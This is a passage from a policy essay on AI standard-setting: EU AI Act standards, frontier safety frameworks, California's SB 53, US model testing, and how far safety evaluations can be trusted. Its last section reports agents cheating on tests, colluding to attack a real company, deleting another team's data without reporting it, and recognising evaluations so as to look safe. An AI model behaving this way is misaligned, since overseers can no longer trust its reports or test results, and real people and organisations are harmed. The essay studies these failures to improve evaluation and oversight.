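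The effect of a small drafting group depends on who is in it. The experts who were "already active" probably included many whose employers paid for their time. But a company gains less from sending delegates through seven countries if only a handful of people write the text. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment.

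ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that some experts in the working groups objected. The chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan that, according to the newsletter, took their concerns into account. ETUC did not say what the experts objected to or how the plan changed the original decision.

The first standard to be ready, EN 18286, seems not to have needed the shortcut. The working group agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began, and the Enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN's catalogue shows that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June, which suggests that the national bodies did vote on the final text. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomed the approval and said that its experts had contributed from the beginning. ANEC's support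 is some evidence that the result was not simply what the large companies wanted, though ANEC also has reason to think well of a text it worked on for years.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October, so it now gives a presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 it covers.

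EN 18286 remains a process standard. Its draft requires providers to define responsibilities, train staff, test their systems, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, but sets no limit on errors or bias. It could not easily set one, because it has to cover every kind of high-risk system. The draft says quality can be understood as "compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" of the Act that apply to providers. Whether compliance makes an AI system safer is a separate question, as it was for CMM ratings. Shrishak gave the example of bias in training data. A company could carry out every step a standard requires for finding and correcting it, "and then the harm may still be there".

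In its checklist for harmonised standards, the Commission tries to avoid this problem by asking for reproducible tests and for requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has sections on competence and resources, but this is hardly the drafters' fault, because Article 17 itself regulates how providers organise their work. Limits on what the systems may do would have to come mostly from the other standards.

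### Late standards and a later law

Those standards were much less advanced. In November 2025, the working group on risk management was still settling disputed comments, and other experts hoped to have working drafts on data quality and bias by the end of that year. The Commission had a cybersecurity draft for early review before the draft went to Enquiry. Another draft was meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but by July 2026 its title mentioned only logging, as the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. CEN and CENELEC had hoped to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the first had been published, still described risk management, cybersecurity and logging as areas that the wider set would cover in future.

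Without a change in the law, many providers would have had to comply from August 2026, when the Official Journal had not yet cited any standards. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission proposed changes to the EU's digital rules in November 2025 as part of a package to reduce burdens on business. In July 2026, Parliament and the member states' governments adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) also reports an August 2028 date for other high-risk systems. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned.

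The delay could have happened even if the committee was trying to protect the public. JTC 21 had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which nobody had done in a harmonised standard before, and it had to reach consensus among some 200 experts. The Commission had also reviewed drafts and sent them back for more work.

Providers of high-risk systems still gained 16 months without the new obligations, and the people those systems assess will wait longer for protection. Small firms that had planned to comply by following the standards got more time but also a longer period of uncertainty. Companies that had wanted ISO/IEC 42001 lost the argument over the text, but settling it took a year, which helped delay rules that would have applied to them.

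## How AI developers' own practices become rules for frontier models

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models began inside the companies that train them, whereas national standards bodies are writing Europe's standards for high-risk AI. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a policy that ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

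In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, count 12 companies that now have a safety framework. They add that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

### One company's framework

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February 2026, and Anthropic issued three further versions by the end of May. Version 3.0 names four capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. For each one, it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do:

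| Capability of the AI system | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as today's | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest routes to such weapons | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
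| Committing sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour and on how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems won't do this |
| Speeding up AI research so that two years of progress take one | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and examine the model's tendencies | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious employees and the AI itself |

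If a new model could guide a biology undergraduate through making a known biological weapon, Anthropic would have to keep its present safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. It also expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation for this capability but doesn't guarantee it. The gap between the recommendation and Anthropic's own commitment is wider for the second capability. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, but it doesn't promise this level of security itself.

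Anthropic also decides whether a model has one of these capabilities. Its staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, other employees criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If their case depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

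Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model with the fourth capability and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, as companies seeking a CMMI rating choose their appraiser, but under stricter conditions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they may publish their criticisms. Another outsider checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could not detect means–ends decoupling.

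### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise in 2023, writing that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 removed this commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The strongest security Anthropic had envisaged might be impossible for one company to achieve. Governments had also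 done less than Anthropic had hoped.

Anthropic's main argument for easing its restrictions, set out in the policy itself, is that safety depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

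Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Separating the description of a risk from the decision to stop may therefore produce more honest reports. The two researchers were initially rather negative about the change but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that its new reports cover some models it uses only internally.

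They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that a leading developer took the danger seriously. A report in which the company calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead would have less effect. They also fear that other companies will cite the change as a reason to weaken their own promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

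The old promise was weaker than it looked, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that it was firm. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this exception to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

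In Version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. Neither condition would be met if there were even one careless competitor at the frontier.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for AI research. Suppose a model can do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic and speeds up progress so that 18 months' worth happens in a year. The old policy would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is 24 months of progress in a year, so this model would not reach it.

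None of this is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because a company's voluntary policy is not a public rule. Such a policy matters more when legislators tell companies to follow their own frameworks, or when regulators treat those frameworks as the normal way to manage risk.

### From company practice to industry practice

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its first stated task is to "identify best practices and support standards development", and its *Annual Report* (2025) lists safety frameworks among the Forum's four areas of work.

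The Frontier Model Forum began a series of technical reports on frameworks in April 2025. Its June report, *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), describes how member companies choose which risks to cover and how they set thresholds. This is useful because few outsiders have tried to choose risks or set thresholds themselves. But a survey of what members do can't show that they cover the right risks or that their thresholds are low enough.

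The Forum acknowledges that deciding which risks are worth accepting requires public debate and input from many groups. It also takes its members' experience to standard-setters. In 2024 it sent the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, comments on guidance about the misuse of models, and in 2025 it sent NIST comments on an outline for a testing standard. Consumer groups and academics can comment too, but they can't draw on the internal procedures of several leading developers.

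### Europe's code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the few that pose "systemic" risks. It also provided for a code of practice that companies could use to show compliance. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission, not the companies, led the drafting, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Rational, by contrast, had drafted UML itself. The European Commission reported that nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024 and then divided into four working groups to discuss successive drafts.

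In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected to technology companies' access, reporting that the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" (quoted in Kroet (2025), *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Companies, however, objected to the rules themselves. The campaigners' report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, cites a confidential paper in which Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". An industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the code.

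The most important documented change concerns fundamental rights. Early drafts listed violations of these rights among the main systemic risks. The third draft, from March 2025, moved them to a second category, which developers had to address only if they found such a risk themselves. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* gives four main risks in the final list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people.

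Suppose a recruitment website builds a tool on a general-purpose model, and the tool ranks disabled applicants too low. Under the early drafts, the model's developer would have had to look for such dangers, but under the third it wouldn't have to unless it had identified a risk. The drafters argued that a developer can't foresee everything its customers will build, so those customers should be responsible. That is reasonable for a hiring tool, but less so if the model has the same bias in every product built on it. CAIDP, an advocacy group, called the move to optional assessment "unacceptable" and contrary to the Act.

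This looks more like capture than most episodes in the software cases. A law set the public purpose, companies pressed for a narrower code, and the next draft was narrower in a way that suited them. But the drafters' explanation is also plausible, and the companies did not get everything they wanted. Industry bodies were still objecting to "burdensome" outside risk assessments in the third draft, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. To establish capture, we would have to show that the drafters would have kept fundamental rights on the main list without the lobbying.

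The final code appeared in July 2025, after missing a May target. About 26 companies signed early, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the Commission's note on the website AI for Less Suffering.

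Signing the code brings a legal benefit. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. Meta, which has not signed, has to prove its compliance with the Act in some other way. The benefit is weaker than a presumption of conformity because, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The signatories have also set up a task force to help apply the code consistently. The Commission's AI Office chairs it, so the companies can influence how others interpret the code but do not have the final say.

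The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and employees can report violations confidentially.

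These powers matter because the law covers more risks than the code's main list. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) still lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Office could therefore ask about a risk that a developer may pass over under the code.

### California's law on published frameworks

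In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their work led to SB 53, a less strict bill that he signed in September 2025. Legislators built it around voluntary frameworks, which developers had invented. In a finding at the start of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they called these frameworks "an industry best practice" and added that not all companies reported enough. Developers did not simply write their own law, however, since three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

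The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any standard, so a company could presumably cite ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission refused to accept for quality management, or practices it had helped the Frontier Model Forum identify.

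The law requires a company to follow its current framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. Suppose a framework promises that outsiders will test every new model for two weeks before release. If the company releases a model after one week of testing, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If the company first changes the promise to one week, it only has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

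Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this objection. The advocacy group preferred New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group also wanted federal agencies to set standards. Although it objected to companies writing their own rules, it suggested that these standards could draw on best practices from the industry's own commitments.

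An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers, from 2030, to have annual outside audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*). The enacted text only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. The penalty is also small. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and the share is even lower for larger companies.

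The law could still change behaviour. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, and a lawsuit would damage a company's reputation whatever the size of the fine. But the law may enforce a different document from the one the public knows. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, which leaves it freer to change its Responsible Scaling Policy. The separation has an innocent purpose, since a company may be more ambitious in a voluntary policy if it can't be sued for breaking a promise.

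### Government testing in the United States

The American government also tests models itself. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so that officials can see what a model can do. CAISI is also the industry's main contact in government and helps develop best practices, which gives companies a direct way to influence official guidance.

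On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the draft proposed a 90-day government review before release, which the final order cut to 30 days.

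*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) orders officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

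Commentators first disagreed about whether the order was too weak. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought it had the right structure but should have been mandatory. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory support, and that courts would have blocked an attempt.

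Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

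The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its product can't freely refuse a request. The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from a position more favourable to the technology industry. They are right about the practical effect for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for approval before a general release, but two cases in one month do not show that every later model needed approval.

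The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had still not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders don't know which models it covers or how officials choose trusted partners. The software committees also kept some things secret, but anyone willing to pay could read their finished standards. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't check whether the rules favour a particular company or whether developers persuaded officials to adopt thresholds that their models already met.

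### Expertise or a convenient standard

A good argument for starting from company practice is that developers run the largest models, see how people misuse them and know which safeguards fail. A legislature that had written fixed thresholds into law in 2023 would probably have had to rewrite them, since Anthropic could not make its own thresholds work as planned. Officials also need the developers' help to run the tests on unreleased models, whether or not the tests measure danger well.

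Companies can also write requirements that they already meet. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined its higher safety levels "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Any company that writes its own standard has this option, and few would admit to using it.

Researchers could help separate the two explanations by listing each requirement in a code or framework and finding out when each large developer first met it. If a code has ten requirements and every large signatory met nine of them before the first draft, the drafters mostly recorded existing practice. The code might still do good by making slower companies catch up, which was one of the California legislators' stated reasons for SB 53.

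Anthropic's history is mixed evidence. Its 2023 policy called for safeguards the company did not yet have. Anthropic developed new filters to meet its own requirements and activated the safeguards in May 2025, which fits the view that experts were trying to raise the standard. But in version 3.0 of the policy, the firmest commitment on weapons is to maintain those same safeguards, while more demanding security has become a recommendation for the industry.

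A company's reasons for revising a rule are also evidence of whether it is responding to new knowledge or to commercial pressure. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently, because it had concluded that the level of ability it had originally set did not justify stronger safeguards. Rules should change this way when experts learn something. In 2026, it gave up its promise to pause mainly because of competition and the difficulty of acting alone, and did not argue that the danger had receded. This is closer to what one would expect if commercial pressure limits how strict a company will make its own rules, although the competitive problem may be real.

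If outside experts with the same access, such as CAISI's staff or the EU's scientific panel, independently chose thresholds close to the companies', expertise would be the better explanation. Self-interest would be the better explanation if the experts repeatedly chose stricter thresholds and the companies objected only to the expense. CAISI has done 40 evaluations, so developers are no longer the only people with practical knowledge of these models.

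Small developers have so far avoided most of the cost. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and the European code's safety chapter applies to only a few companies. These thresholds put the burden on large companies, whereas Stigler would have expected those companies to seek rules that burden new rivals. The European fines are an exception, since the maximum is 15 percent of turnover for a general-purpose model developer with €100 million in turnover but 3 percent for one with €10 billion.

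Small companies that build products on someone else's model are more exposed. The European code shifted more of the responsibility for fundamental rights to them, although they can't inspect how the developer trained the model. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners, other businesses had to wait. If a company sets its threshold too high, most of the people harmed by a resulting attack or accident will have had no part in choosing it.

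## Whether passing AI evaluations shows that a model is safe

Frontier developers' safety frameworks, and the laws built around them, depend on safety evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do or tends to do something harmful. For example, a company that promises stronger safeguards once a model can help someone make a biological weapon has to test for that ability.

A low score on a test of what a model can do is reassuring, but a tester who makes little effort to get the best out of the model is likely to produce one. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) appear more capable when testers let them use more computing power. A developer whose framework requires expensive safeguards after a high score therefore has a reason to put less effort into testing. A test of what a model tends to do can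 mislead for a different reason, because the model may behave differently outside the test.

### From a prompt to a score

In one question from BBQ, a common test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to choose who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct. A program compares each choice with the answer key, and the score is the share of questions the model got right. When the answer is a paragraph instead of a letter, a person or a second AI model has to judge it.

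Testing an agent takes more work. The tester builds a simulated workplace, gives the agent a job and records what it does. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

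Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can record whenever an agent takes one. This makes the scoring more reliable, though it may miss shortcuts the designer did not plant.

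### Who runs the tests

Most public data on model safety come from the developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Gray Swan's results. Developers also have outside firms build some of their tests. Government institutes such as AISI test models too, but AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, so it needs the companies' goodwill.

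In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation that followed shows how good outside access can be. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes what two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

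They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been exchanging messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack on a real company. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could do better on the test.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could redact their report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data, and gave them more complete records. This compares well with a CMM appraisal, in which the company chose the appraiser and had a say in the sample. But METR's access still depended on OpenAI's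 willingness to extend it.

### What 300 clean results show

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 different dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That is about 4.9 percent for a failure rate of 1 percent, and about 22 percent for a rate of 0.5 percent.

If a model passes all 300 tests in an evaluation, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1 percent, but can't rule out a rate of 0.5 percent. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests. A limit of 1 percent may still be too high. If people send the model a million requests like those in the tests each day, a 1 percent failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about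 three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also requires independent tests. Suppose the tester wrote only 60 requests and sent each of them five times. If the model always responds to the same request the same way, the repeats add no information, and 60 clean results only put the failure rate below about 5 percent. Models vary somewhat from run to run, so the correct upper limit would be between 1 and 5 percent.

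The calculation also doesn't cover conditions that the tester left out, however many tests there are. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been marked as accepted, 94 percent of them cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work.

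Suppose a tester runs 300 agents, each working alone, sees no cheating and estimates that the cheating rate is below 1 percent. A customer then uses the agents in teams, where one agent in 50 sees an accepted cheat. If 94 percent of those agents cheat, they alone bring the overall rate to 1.9 percent. The tester's estimate was correct for agents working alone, but it didn't cover agents working in teams.

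### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. AI evaluations can lack it, and so could maturity ratings, because a company could score well on its process without writing better software. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences. Each paper introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions with a scoring method.

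About 78 percent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment tests, for example, are often meant to measure properties that people disagree about, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 53 percent gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

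The reviewers had to use judgment, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement score averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only about 8 percent of the benchmarks dealt with alignment, so the review is mainly evidence about capability tests. There is no obvious reason to expect safety tests to do better, because harmlessness is harder to define than skill at arithmetic.

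An older criticism of safety tests was that they actually measured general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, calculated from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and then checked whether the models that scored highest on capability also scored highest on safety.

The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI model judges the answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low, and the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the resulting rise in its "alignment" score as progress on safety.

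These two examples are easy to criticize because both mainly measure which answers people like. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a safety test is invalid. A more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, as Ren and colleagues accept, though they note that it could also do more harm if misused.

Safety tests on the same subject often rank models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and used a subset of the results for the main comparison. If two tests both measure bias, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. Capability tests mostly did this, but correlations between safety tests were frequently close to zero or negative for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content.

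Developers often report BBQ's accuracy score as their only result on bias, but it ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. This may be because either prejudice or poor reasoning could lead a model to answer "John" to the question about Maria and John. The scoring method also mattered, since a shared format predicted the correlation between two tests better than a shared subject did.

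Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made. "Bias" may cover several properties that have little to do with each other, in which case good tests of each would disagree. Whether the tests are flawed or measure different properties, they cause trouble for a rule that requires companies to pass a recognised test of bias. If the tests rank models differently, each company can choose the one that suits its model. The study left out tests with more than one exchange, so its results don't cover agents.

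Even a valid test may measure only part of what a buyer cares about. In the same data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A test that counts only refusals of harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything, even though that model would be useless.

### Choosing which score to publish

A company can also improve its result by taking the same test many times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, whose public ranking had become the best-known measure of AI progress. The study combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

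"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, found that the organisers of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested any in that period, and Singh and colleagues suspect that only some providers knew they could.

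To see how much luck could affect the results, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, implying a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points above its true level. In practice the versions differ, so the top score partly reflects a better model and partly luck. The paper also simulates the gain, but its figures conflict (about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another), so the experiment with identical copies is more convincing.

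Training on data from the Arena helped even more. When Singh and colleagues added this data to a model's training, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. Like skill at paperwork in a CMM appraisal, such training raises the score much more than the quality. Companies with more models in the Arena collected more of the data.

Most of the paper's lead authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competed in the same ranking, and they say dissatisfaction with the ranking prompted the research. They disclosed this, and the experiment's validity does not depend on their motives. They also offer an innocent explanation for the organisers' conduct, which is that the Arena began as an academic project and its problems may have grown out of a series of small concessions to large providers. Private testing also has a legitimate use,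 because developers usually finish with several candidates and have to pick one.

Chatbot Arena doesn't test safety, but the same selection can happen with tests that do. A developer that runs a safety test on ten near-final versions and releases the one that scores best will tend to publish an inflated score, even if nobody intends to mislead.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI model can pick up signs that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it notices these signs, it can pass by recognizing the test and still behave badly in ordinary use.

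If the model recognised 240 of the 300 tests in the earlier example, and would have passed those however it behaves in real use, only the other 60 clean results are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. If it recognised all 300, we would learn nothing from the results about how it behaves when unobserved. These are worst cases, because a model may recognise a test and still act as it would have anyway. A tester usually can't tell whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour.

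In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by the four models they tested, but they listed the models' recognition of tests and the range of scenarios as limits on this result. After earlier tests of this kind, AISI also cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, and that the tests might never offer it such an opportunity.

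In April 2026, AISI reported on whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage that had already begun. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. Opus 4.7 may have been the safest of the three or just the best at noticing the test. AISI advised readers to interpret the results cautiously because models were becoming more aware of evaluations.

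Models can also make the opposite mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had open internet access and testers had switched off some safety filters. Across 122 runs, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted the developers of a real software project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model's written reasoning described the website as probably real, but the model seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, says it is uncertain how far the model understood that it was acting against real people.

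Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in September. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude online. If a model behaves recklessly because it treats its environment as simulated, the test may overstate how dangerous it would be in normal use.

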